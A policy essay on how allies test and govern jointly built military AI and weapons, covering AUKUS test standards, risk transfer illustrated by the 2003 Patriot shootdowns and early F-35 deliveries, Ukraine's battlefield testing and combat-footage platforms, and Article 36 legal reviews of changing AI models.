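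A strict buyer can raise standards instead. General Atomics says the MQ-9B has safety features found on no other large uncrewed aircraft, and it added them to meet a standard that its foreign customers cared about. Britain and Australia together could try something similar with undersea payloads by stating in the first contracts what evidence they want. They would have more influence then than after they had built their fleets around an American product.

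### What would prove the argument

Proof that joint programmes spread common standards would be a national test rule that changed because of a joint programme and also applies to the country's other projects. Europe's experience before 2008 shows how easily common practice can stay inside one programme. There should be a record of why officials changed the rule. A comparison would also help, ideally with a similar country that stayed out of the programme.

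Similar texts are not enough to show that cooperation spread a standard. By 2015, for example, Britain had two sets of airworthiness rules close to the European ones. It had published the first, on managing the continuing airworthiness of individual aircraft, in June 2012, while the European version was still in draft. Britain acted because an inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan had called for better management. British experience with the rule then helped to shape the European draft.

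The other rule, on approving maintenance organisations, is stronger evidence that joint programmes spread standards. Britain, France and Spain all adopted the European text, which replaced a British standard. They then began recognising each other's systems to support the A400M, a transport aircraft they had developed with other European countries. The aim was for one country's approval of a maintenance firm to count in the others with little further checking. But the rule covers who may maintain aircraft, not how to test them. Britain might also have adopted something like it without the A400M, because military regulators were already moving toward civil rules.

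There is no public example of a joint military AI programme spreading common standards. The Australian Department of Defence's account of AUKUS trials up to July 2026 mentions no common rule for testing. The Pentagon adapted a responsible AI checklist for NATO, but the checklist did not come from a joint weapon programme.

The AUKUS test and reference environment, which the Royal Navy listed among its plans for 2026, is the best candidate for proving that joint programmes spread common standards. It would begin to do so if, for example, Britain revised JSP 936 to require all its naval drones to be tested there, including those that no ally had helped to build. Canada would be a useful comparison because it is a close ally of all three AUKUS members but does not belong to the pact. If Canada adopted the same rule at about the same time, the cause would more likely be NATO or some other shared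 influence than AUKUS.

A government could have changed a classified test procedure without outsiders knowing. Joint work on military AI is also at an early stage. European regulators took more than six years after the ministers' mandate to approve most of the common airworthiness rules, even though they could borrow heavily from civil aviation. The AUKUS partners held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 and have no comparable civil code to copy.

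## The argument that joint programmes shift risk to a partner

Until the AUKUS partners agree on common tests, each will sometimes rely on software that another has tested by its own methods. If the software fails, the sailors harmed may be from a country that had no say in how much testing was enough. This is the basis of the argument that joint programmes shift risk from one partner to another.

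### Telling a transfer from a bargain

Burden sharing is about who pays. Australia's share of the F-35 test budget, for example, was 3%. Risk sharing means that each partner bears part of a risk they all understand, as when three governments fund a payload that may not work. Risk transfer means that one partner bears harm, cost or blame that would otherwise fall on another.

Sharing risk and transferring it can look the same from outside, because either may leave a partner with a loss. A practical test is whether the partner knew of the risk, had a real choice about taking it, and received something in return. If so, the partner made a bargain, even if it turned out badly. Britain made such a bargain when it decided to fly the RC-135 on thin safety evidence, since officials knew what was missing, could have refused, and got an aircraft they badly wanted.

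Knowing about the risk matters most, because a government that is unaware of a risk cannot refuse it or ask for anything in return. A real choice also requires an acceptable alternative, such as waiting, running its own tests or buying something else. The risk must also have been the other partner's originally. If an ally's equipment kills a country's soldiers, the ally has transferred risk only if it avoided some harm, cost or blame of its own.

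### Why partners might test too little

According to this argument, each partner in a joint programme is tempted to test less and rely on the others, because testing is costly and its results are useful to every partner. The partner with the least access to the evidence then bears the most risk from whatever remains unknown.

Much of this reasoning comes from the economics of alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats defence as a collective good, meaning one that a group cannot easily withhold from any member, or can extend to more members at little extra cost. An alliance that deters an attack protects the members that spent little on defence as well as those that spent a lot.

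They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Alone, each would buy some defence, and Big would buy more because it values defence more highly. Once they are allies, Little benefits from Big's forces for free. Since these already exceed what Little would have bought, Little buys none. If the model also assumes that free defence makes Little feel richer, Little still buys some, but less than its share.

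Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that alliances spend too little on their common purpose and that larger members pay more than their share. NATO's figures for 1964 roughly fit this pattern. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%, although Portugal and Turkey spent a larger share than Germany.

Test results are like defence in this respect, because allies can copy a report for almost nothing. Suppose Big and Little share a sonar model and every 100 trials cost £1 million. The table gives invented values for what each further 100 trials are worth to them.

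| Trials | Worth to Big | Worth to Little | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | £5.0m | £2.0m | £7.0m |
| Second 100 | £3.0m | £1.2m | £4.2m |
| Third 100 | £1.5m | £0.6m | £2.1m |
| Fourth 100 | £0.8m | £0.3m | £1.1m |

Working alone, Big would run 300 trials and Little would run 200, because each country stops when the next hundred trials are worth less than they cost. If they share results, Big still runs 300 and Little runs none. A fourth hundred would be worth £1.1 million to the two countries together, so they ought to run it, but neither will pay for it alone.

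This benefits Little, which has the results of 300 trials instead of 200 and paid nothing. In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, small members exploit large ones, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint that a powerful partner shifts risk onto a weak one.

The complaint makes more sense given that a country can withhold test results, but not deterrence, and that it designs tests to answer its own questions. Suppose only 100 of Big's 300 trials took place in waters like Little's, and Little knows this. Little will then run another 100 itself, because they are worth £1.2 million to it. This gives it as much relevant evidence as it would have bought alone, at half the price.

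But if Little sees only the total number of trials, it will run no additional ones. After 300 trials without a failure, it will believe that the failure rate is below about 1%, although the 100 relevant trials support only a bound of about 3%. This is how free riding, or using a collective good without paying for it, can become risk transfer. Big avoids paying for more trials or losing a sale, and Little bears the extra failures without having agreed to.

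A second reason for too little testing is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully, particularly if the insurer can't watch. Suppose another month of testing would cost £2 million and cut the chance of a £100 million accident by three percentage points. It would prevent £3 million of losses on average, so it is worth doing. But if a partner would bear half of those losses, the tester itself saves only £1.5 million and has a reason to skip the month.

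But the partner with the least evidence doesn't always bear the most risk. Australian crews flew the AUKUS sonar software before British crews did, so they took on more of the risk but also collected more of the evidence.

Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed for an exception in all-out war, when countries may want so much defence that an ally's contribution doesn't reduce their own. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew. The exception may not apply to testing, because a government that spends freely on a war may still skip trials that delay equipment its troops want now.

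### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The RAF's Board of Inquiry identified eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot and how its crew used it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

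One factor was how Patriot's computer classified missiles, which it did partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, also failed. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted signal, most likely because a power supply had failed without any warning to the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and had a poor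 picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, but the Army trained crews to fire early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reported that a separate American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this happened despite a precaution that commanders had taken after the Tornado shootdown. They had left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before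 firing.

Radar interference then produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired. The interceptor hit the F/A-18.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) summarised a different account from US Central Command. In this account, two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, each one's report had made the others more confident, and the centre had ordered the launch. The accounts differ on whether anybody meant to fire, but in both, people relied on a wrong classification.

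Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was unsuitable for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

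Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a mistake. The comparison is rough, since many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several, but no ally could realistically have run so many trials. The weakness in the encrypted identification system was much easier to find. It had already appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

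After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the identification system and safe return routes for aircraft. The RAF's commander of strike forces recommended checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning that covered every kind of IFF failure.

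Britain chose to join the war, and a senior RAF officer worked in the American-led air operations centre, but the Tornado crew followed a published route whose planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries. Britain also benefited, since Patriot protected coalition troops. However, it seems to have been poorly informed about the risk, as it probably did not know how broad the American classification criteria were.

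Even so, "transfer" is the wrong word for most of this, because the United States also bore the risk and lost one of its own pilots 11 days later. The shootdowns are better described as examples of coalition risk, the danger that allies who fight together pose to each other.

Patriot was an American system that Britain had no part in designing, so its failures do not show that building weapons together is dangerous. British engineers inside the programme might have asked why the computer's criteria covered every anti-radiation missile in the world, but they could not have prevented a failed power supply or delivered the missing radios. The lesson for joint programmes is that one country's software settings can kill another country's crew. The Cove drew a similar lesson for Australian soldiers, that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. If three navies train a sonar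 classifier on hostile submarines from around the world, they may repeat Patriot's mistake of overly broad criteria, and the mistake would be harder to see because nobody would have written the criteria down.

Patriot might have provided a better test of co-development. In 2005 the US Army planned to replace it gradually with the Medium Extended Air Defense System, which American and European firms were developing together. The Defense Science Board thought the new system could incorporate the lessons of Iraq, though it expected the international arrangement to make this harder. The United States decided in 2011 not to buy the system.

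Allies can also depend on each other for evidence after an accident. The RAF board had access to the wreckage and to American witness statements, and praised the US Army's cooperation. Six days after the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attacked a British armoured vehicle, killing one soldier. In that case, however, Britain delayed its Board of Inquiry until the American report was available, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

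### F-35s delivered before testing ended

The F-35 is better evidence on co-development, because seven allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway) contributed to its development, production and upkeep. Ten other countries are buying it as customers.

Initial operational testing of the F-35 ended in September 2023. The United States approved full-rate production in March 2024, a step that normally follows proof that a system performs acceptably. By May, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had already delivered more than 990 aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* counted 628 produced for the American services by the end of September 2023, excluding those assigned to developmental testing. The difference suggests that allies and other customers had about 360, including countries such as Japan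 and Israel that were not development partners. The number in September 2023 was probably somewhat lower, because the counts are eight months apart.

Officials and testers knew about several problems while deliveries continued.

| Problem | What officials or testers found | Effect on owners |
|---|---|---|
| Engine cooling | In 2008 Lockheed Martin found that the cooling system needed more air pressure from the engine than planned | More wear, more maintenance and a shorter engine life |
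| Gun | It could not hit the targets in lethality tests, because of design and installation faults | Less confidence in the gun |
| Readiness | Only 30% of the American fleet could perform all its missions in the year to September 2023 | Fewer aircraft for combat and training |
| New computer hardware | Testers had completed 32 of 205 planned flights by September 2023 | Late deliveries |

The decision not to change the F-35's engine is the clearest example of passing costs on to others. In 2013 Lockheed Martin asked for a change to the engine so that it could supply more air. Programme officials decided that it was too late and kept the original design, knowing that engines would wear out faster. The Pentagon led the programme, but the decision affects every country that flies the F-35, including customers that had no part in it. The Pentagon, which has the largest fleet, is affected too.

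Aircraft bought before tests are complete usually need retrofits to bring them up to a later standard, and the owner generally pays for these unless the manufacturer has agreed to. If a fix cost $5 million per aircraft, a country with 30 early aircraft would pay $150 million, which a country that waited could avoid. The extra cost therefore falls on early buyers, the largest of which was the United States. GAO's cost figures cover the Pentagon's planned fleet of 2,470 aircraft, so they don't show what each ally has spent.

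The allies' position weakened when the programme moved on to software upgrades. Four countries had agreed to do the initial operational testing together. But DOT&E (2024) reported that an American team ran the operational tests of two later versions of the software between April 2021 and June 2022 without foreign partners.

New versions often caused problems in functions that had worked before. The programme had planned to release one every six months but could not keep to that schedule, and flight testing became a cycle of flying, fixing and flying again. From July 2022, American testers also did about 16 months of reliability work without an annual plan that DOT&E had approved.

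A partner that had helped test the original aircraft therefore had good evidence about software that was going out of date. The follow-on test arrangement that Australia and Britain have since joined should reduce this problem. With AI models, retraining could make a partner's test evidence out of date much sooner.

### What the allies got in return

The usual defence of the F-35 programme, that allies knowingly accepted early aircraft, is largely true. GAO reviewed the programme every year from 2001 and DOT&E published annual reports on its faults, so anyone could know that tests were unfinished. After the last open-air weapons trial in June 2021, 64 simulated trials remained and customers already had more than 700 aircraft, according to Flying's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says*. Allies could know that they were buying before those trials were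 complete, though not what the trials would find. In return they got a stealth fighter years earlier, and partner countries' companies got work making parts.

It is harder to judge whether they had a real choice. A government can refuse early aircraft before it signs a contract, but its options shrink once it has retired its old fighters and its factories depend on the programme. A buyer can still refuse at that stage, as the American services did in 2023 when they declined to accept aircraft with the new computer hardware until more testing was complete, a hold that lasted a year. By 2025 Lockheed Martin expected to begin delivering combat-capable versions in 2026, three years late, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A customer waiting for 30 aircraft has less power to hurry a manufacturer than one waiting for hundreds.

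The United States also took the same risks with more aircraft. It had roughly 63% of the aircraft when testing ended, and by 2026 it operated more than 800, according to GAO. This is a strong reply to the charge of moral hazard, because a government whose own pilots fly most of the aircraft has good reason to look for faults.

The United States also agreed to pay 82% of the initial test budget, which was more than its share of the aircraft, as Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected. Canada, Denmark, Italy and Norway did not join the test agreement. If anyone was free riding on testing, it was probably some of the smaller partners.

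The total number of aircraft is a poor measure of how exposed each country is. If a fault grounds every F-35, the United States can still fly other fighters, but a small country that has replaced its whole fighter force with F-35s cannot. The small country should therefore want more evidence than the United States does before accepting the same aircraft.

Defenders also point out that joint testing found faults that no partner would have found alone. This must be true of the small partners. Besides the simulated trials, testers flew 89 open-air missions and carried out 75 live weapon events. Few air forces could have afforded this programme, and neither Denmark nor Norway could have run it alone.

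There is much less evidence that the United States needed its allies to find the faults. DOT&E used data from allied test squadrons only in limited cases, to assess the aircraft's reliability and ease of maintenance. Allies may have contributed more through their staff on the test team, but the public record contains no example of a fault that only they caught.

The first AUKUS undersea payloads will have some of the same protection, because British sailors will also depend on the three payloads that Britain is leading. That protection is weaker for modes or waters that matter only to Australia or the United States. It could also disappear after an update if one country retrains the software and the others receive it without the test results. Each navy could keep the right to stay on the version it has tested until it has seen results for the next one. The three fleets might then run different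 versions for months, making it harder to work together, but each would know which version its test results covered.

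## Testing AI weapons in Ukraine's war

The AUKUS navies are not under attack, so they can stay on an older version of their software while they wait for test results. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022 and often can't wait. Its forces try out new weapons in battle, and since 2025 it has invited companies from NATO countries to try out theirs there too. Ukraine is a NATO partner, not a member, so the allies have no treaty duty to defend it.

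### The agreements

NATO (2026) announced that Ukraine and DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, signed a memorandum on 29 October 2026 to develop and test technologies together. It is DIANA's first agreement of this kind with a partner country. *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that DIANA will help Ukrainian developers understand NATO's requirements and find places to test. NATO called the arrangement reciprocal, and DIANA's acting managing director, Jyoti Hirani-Driver, said, "We have an enormous amount to learn from Ukraine."

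The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026) also mentions extra money for joint projects and tests of new products, "including in Ukraine". Ukraine will keep building a catalogue of drones, ground robots, radars and electronic warfare systems, and plans to synchronise it with those of NATO members. Each entry is to include the product's readiness and test results, and officials are to use the catalogue when deciding what to buy. The ministry does not describe a common test method, so buyers may be unable to compare the results.

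In June 2025 Britain signed its own three-year deal with Ukraine, under which British factories use battlefield data to design, test and mass-produce drones for Ukraine's forces, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. On 24 August 2026 the two countries added an AI partnership. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* covers "co-developed models" and "joint assurance" but creates no legal obligations. Building models together would count as joint design, but so far the two countries have mostly shared data.

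### From prototype to report

Brave1, a Ukrainian state-backed defence technology cluster, launched its Test in Ukraine scheme in July 2025. A foreign company applies, Brave1 checks whether the product is suitable, and the two agree on how to test it. The company can then join the tests in Ukraine, or send the product, train the users online and wait for a report. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, these reports contain performance analysis and comments from the troops.

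Within a month, about 45 foreign companies had applied to test products including drones, missiles, lasers and AI systems, according to DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* (2025). At the launch, Brave1 did not disclose which companies were involved, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *New technologies against Russia* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't easily follow a product from trial to sale.

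Despite the scheme's name, some testing takes place well away from the enemy. The first foreign participant, the German company Diehl, tested its ground robot at a brigade's training ground.

Companies can also test in other ways, which Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine* describes for Lithuanian firms. In April 2026, the Ukrainian government added another by adopting Resolution 489, which allows the defence ministry to buy new products specifically to try them in combat.

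| Route | Who runs the trial | Where | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in Ukraine | The maker, or Brave1 on its behalf | Training grounds or the front | A report and comments from troops |
| Iron Range | The Ukrainian state, free of charge | Military ranges, using a set method | Official conclusions and an expert report |
| Direct arrangement | A military unit and the maker | The unit's own operations | The unit's feedback |
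| Resolution 489 | Units that the ministry selects | Combat | A report on whether the product works as claimed and whether to adopt it |

Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, had recommended changes to the old practice. Its *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026) says new products had reached combat units in an unsystematic and uncontrolled way. Under the resolution, the ministry considers the maker's description and any earlier test results before it buys. Foreign makers are eligible, and their profit may not exceed 25% of the production cost, according to a summary by the law firm Asters, *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). The unit's report can include log files, video and intercepted radio traffic. If it is favourable, the ministry can start supplying the product to the armed forces.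 A unit in combat thus does much of the testing that separate developmental and operational testers would do in peacetime.

### Who owns the footage

Allies can also use Ukraine's combat experience without sending equipment there. Avengers Labs, the defence ministry's platform for training AI, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management system. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a detection system trained on these frames finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

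Resolution 310 of March 2026 allows companies to train and test models on Ukraine's platform of combat footage but bars them from copying or extracting the data. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that up to 12 British defence companies would be able to train models on these terms. Each company's contract sets the territory and duration of its access and whether it pays, though access is free for Ukrainian companies.

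It is less clear who owns a model that a British company trains there. Asters' list of terms that every access contract must settle does not include model ownership. A separate Ukrainian policy, approved in April 2026, calls for contracts to specify who owns the results of defence development, but it mainly covers technology that the state created or paid for. The resolution also treats trained models as military goods, so taking one abroad may require Ukrainian export approval. The Lithuanian agency warns that information gathered in tests can fall under state secrecy rules, which might stop a company from showing its own trial results to its government.

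In Ukraine, unlike in the F-35 programme, the poorer partner owns the evidence, so British officials who want to know which recordings were used to train a model will have to ask Kyiv.

Ukraine is more open with what it learns about Russian weapons. Its TrophyLab platform holds samples of more than 200 captured items, and approved users can request hardware and test it to destruction. They upload their research, and other users can read it once the platform has checked it. Chapple (2026) reported in *Trophylab* that the platform had admitted 376 foreign companies and agencies by October 2026. This is closer to shared testing than most of the AUKUS trials are, though it covers the enemy's equipment and not the allies' AI.

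### What a combat trial can't show

A trial in Ukraine exposes a weapon to conditions that a peacetime range can only imitate, such as an enemy who changes his jamming when he notices a drone getting through. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* describes footage of soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to escape, little of which an army at peace could record. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence companies, says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that Ukraine's main advantage is that it constantly updates its data.

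But many failures leave no record, so the maker lacks evidence about the drones it most needs to understand. In a hypothetical example, a unit launches 100 drones with automatic guidance. Forty disappear without sending back any video of the attack, and 45 of the other 60 hit their targets, for a recorded success rate of 75%. The true rate is 45% if all the missing drones failed and 85% if they all succeeded. Jamming probably explains many of the losses, so the true rate is likely to be nearer 45%.

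The ministry's 70% figure has a similar weakness. Nobody has a full list of the enemy targets in a combat video, so the ministry presumably compares the software with what people found. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, people find 80 of them, and the software finds 56 of those 80. It has found 70% of the known targets but only 56% of all the vehicles. The ministry also gives no figure for false alarms, which would exceed 100,000 a month at just one per video stream.

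Combat also offers no controlled comparison. Engineers on a test range can fly two versions of a drone at the same vehicle in the same weather, but a crew at the front might save the better version for the hardest targets, and it could then score lower.

Test results from Ukraine may not apply elsewhere. Ukraine's recordings show mostly one enemy's equipment in one country's landscape. They also age quickly because Ukrainian drone designs reportedly change every six weeks, so a six-month-old report may describe a drone four designs out of date. One Ukrainian developer, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a distant attack drone and following a small quadcopter 200 metres away are different problems that each need their own training and evaluation. Other developers complained that much battlefield data is uneven in quality, and that cleaning and labelling it is the expensive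 part.

Ukraine has more combat data than any other country, but it also tests AI weapons outside combat. Its defence ministry and Brave1 have run a large trial of drones with automatic guidance against moving ground targets, according to *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням* (2026) in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The ministry's AI centre is also building simulations for testing, according to the ministry's *Defense AI Center “A1*.

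### Who bears the risk

Critics can argue that these schemes shift the most dangerous part of testing, the first use against a real enemy, onto Ukrainians. If a German or British prototype goes to Ukraine first, its early failures harm Ukrainian soldiers, and German or British soldiers later get the improved version. If guidance software mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, the victims are likely to be Ukrainian civilians, while the engineers may be in another country. *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, listed no reported harm at the launch but named "significant risks". Digital State UA's description of the scheme covers what happens to damaged equipment but not to injured people.

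Testing AI weapons in Ukraine's war may be a transfer of risk or a bargain, depending on whether those who bear the risk know about it, chose it and get something in return. The answers differ for the Ukrainian state, its soldiers and its civilians.

The Ukrainian state comes closest to getting a fair bargain. Its officials understand the front better than any foreign company does, although the company knows more about its own prototype. The officials designed the testing schemes and can reject products, and with 45 applicants in the first month they had some choice. But Ukraine's need for weapons weakens its position, particularly with a large ally that also supplies its ammunition and missiles.

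Soldiers have less choice, because they can't usually refuse a weapon their commanders issue. They do learn how it performs by using it, and under Resolution 489 the units judge whether a product works. As with Britain's grounded Chinooks, the unproven machine may also be safer than the alternative. A Ukrainian platoon without a ground robot may have to carry its own supplies under fire.

Civilians near the front neither know the risk of these tests nor choose to bear it. They benefit only if the weapons help to hold off the Russian army. That benefit may be very large, but they did not agree to accept the risk in exchange for it. For them, the arrangement is closest to a transfer of risk, although their own government made the decision.

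Ukraine argues that it gains weapons, income and influence. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* reports that in March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the sharing of data "win-win", because partners would train on real footage while Ukraine got autonomous systems for the front faster. A simplified procedure for arms transfers abroad took effect in July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026). This should help Ukrainian companies sell products with a combat record.

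Public sources show part of what Britain has given for the data. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* offers Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. It also mentions that the missile maker MBDA may now release classified information on British parts of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine can assemble the weapon locally. DroneXL (2026) counts the missile information as part of what Britain gave in exchange, while the British government presents its release as something announced earlier.

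The missile is a substantial return for Ukraine. The first pilot project is harder to justify as one, because it uses buried fibre-optic cables and Ukrainian data to protect a British defence site from protesters and spies, which does very little for a Ukrainian brigade. The second, on low-power AI chips for drones and robots, could eventually help Ukrainian troops.

### Whether allies now skip their own tests

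If an ally bought a drone based on a Ukrainian test report, it would be recognising Ukraine's testing without first comparing the two countries' methods, a step that airworthiness regulators take. Brave1 has encouraged the idea of buying on the basis of such reports. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Offers Real Battlefield for Foreign Weapon Trials* lists feedback and validation protocols that are meant to help with certification.

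The Pentagon's recent drone purchases are a counterexample. Its Drone Dominance Program held its own contest, Gauntlet, and selected the top 11 performers to receive orders. Two were European companies and one was transatlantic, according to Kliman. Ukrainian products go through American tests too. In October 2026, *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Systems from Phantom Defense Tested in USA* (Safronov, 2026) reported on US trials of a Ukrainian company's Specter systems, although the company could demonstrate them in the war at home.

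The nearest counterexample is the 2025 British production deal, under which factories are to build drones already proven in Ukraine. But those drones are for Ukrainian forces, and British companies still test them. Ukrainian results seem mainly to help buyers decide which products deserve a proper trial. The Lithuanian agency makes a similarly modest claim for Iron Range, calling its conclusions suitable for further development or negotiations.

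This could change, because a ministry short of time will be tempted by a catalogue entry showing that a product has worked in combat. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain is considering the Avengers data for "decision support and target identification functions". Ukrainian footage could supply much of the evidence Britain's directive requires for a war on similar ground against Russian equipment, but very little for one in the Gulf.

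### Whose rules on autonomy

Ukraine's defence ministry describes two common uses of models trained on its data. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. American rules would class this drone as semi-autonomous. In the other, the system enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The system is an autonomous weapon if that logic allows it to attack without human approval, but the ministry does not say whether it does.

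Kliman groups Ukraine with the United States and Israel as countries that use AI for targeting. There is little evidence, however, that Ukraine is moving allied rules closer to its own. ICDS links the American shift towards speed more to China than to Ukraine. The British-Ukrainian declaration calls for "proportionate governance" and contains no rule on human control.

NATO's influence on Ukraine is easier to document, at least on technical standards. Under the DIANA memorandum, Ukrainian developers are meant to learn the alliance's requirements, which Ukraine wants its products to meet so that it can sell them to NATO members. In return, Ukraine expects to help set NATO's innovation priorities. Those priorities determine which weapons get money, not how much control people keep over them. But if NATO funds many drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link, members that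 insist on confirming each attack will find it harder to keep that rule.

Ukraine may have more influence through its data. Lin-Greenberg expected early leaders in AI to shape allied standards, and Ukraine, with 5 million labelled frames, is a good candidate to be one. Its AI centre is working on unified rules for the quality and use of training data, and foreign companies on the platform may well follow them.

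The labels also reflect judgements about who may be attacked. A British model trained in Avengers Labs will tend to treat as a target whatever Ukrainian labellers marked as one. The ministry's public list has a single entry for infantry, though the underlying labels may be more detailed. A British lawyer reviewing the weapon would want to know whether the labels distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or surrendering, but the company could not bring the frames back to Britain to show the lawyer.

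## Legal and financial responsibility for jointly built weapons

The British lawyer who could not examine Ukraine's labels would have been carrying out a weapons review under Article 36. Britain must carry out this review whoever built the weapon. According to *New technologies and implications for states*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the duty covers both development and acquisition, so it applies to a payload that British engineers help to design and to one that Britain buys from Australia.

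Each of the three partners needs its own legal review of a jointly built weapon. An ally's review may be useful evidence, but it can't replace Britain's own, because each country's lawyers assess the weapon against their own country's obligations. Additional Protocol I, for example, forbids weapons that would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, but the United States is not a party and does not accept that rule. American and Australian lawyers could therefore read the same test data and correctly reach different conclusions.

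The United States reviews the legality of new weapons under Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without breaking a treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct such reviews. Lawyers debate whether customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, extends that duty to other states. Buchan (2026) examines that question in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*.

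### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Legal reviewers ask, among other things, whether a weapon is indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a particular military target. For a shell, they can check how far it tends to land from where the gunners aimed. For an AI weapon, the answer depends largely on how often the software mistakes one object for another, so reviewers need test results.

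Suppose a drone's classifier mistakes 2% of fishing boats for enemy craft. In waters where each patrol meets five fishing boats, it will make this mistake about once every ten patrols. In a strait where each patrol meets 500, it will make it about ten times per patrol. A lawyer might approve the drone for the quieter waters and refuse it for the strait. If the partner that trained the classifier releases only its overall accuracy, the lawyer can't estimate how many mistakes to expect in either place.

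Article 36 applies even to states that lack the data. The lawyer can refuse approval, limit the weapon's use to conditions the home navy has tested, or ask for a sealed copy of the model to run on the navy's own recordings. Each option takes time that a government wanting payloads in 2027 does not have.

Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) describes legal reviews as essential but insufficient, partly because methods developed for traditional weapons and earlier software do not transfer straightforwardly to AI. It also discusses sharing how reviews work, when in a system's life they take place and which standards they use. Allies could share this information without releasing any test data. For example, a British lawyer who learned that the American review came before the latest retraining would know to ask about the retrained version.

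Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, so somebody has to decide when an update makes a weapon new. The Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US military academy at West Point, has published several proposals. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when a learning system should trigger a review. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* warns that changes as fast as those on the battlefield in Ukraine would strain American review policy, and argues that the United States should consider changing the policy before it faces the problem itself.

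One workable approach would be to approve a model along with limits on later changes. Engineers could retrain it on new recordings from the same waters, but adding a type of target or switching on an automatic mode would require another legal review. Partners in a joint programme would need to agree on those limits. Otherwise, an update that Australia considered routine could leave Britain with a weapon its lawyers had never approved.

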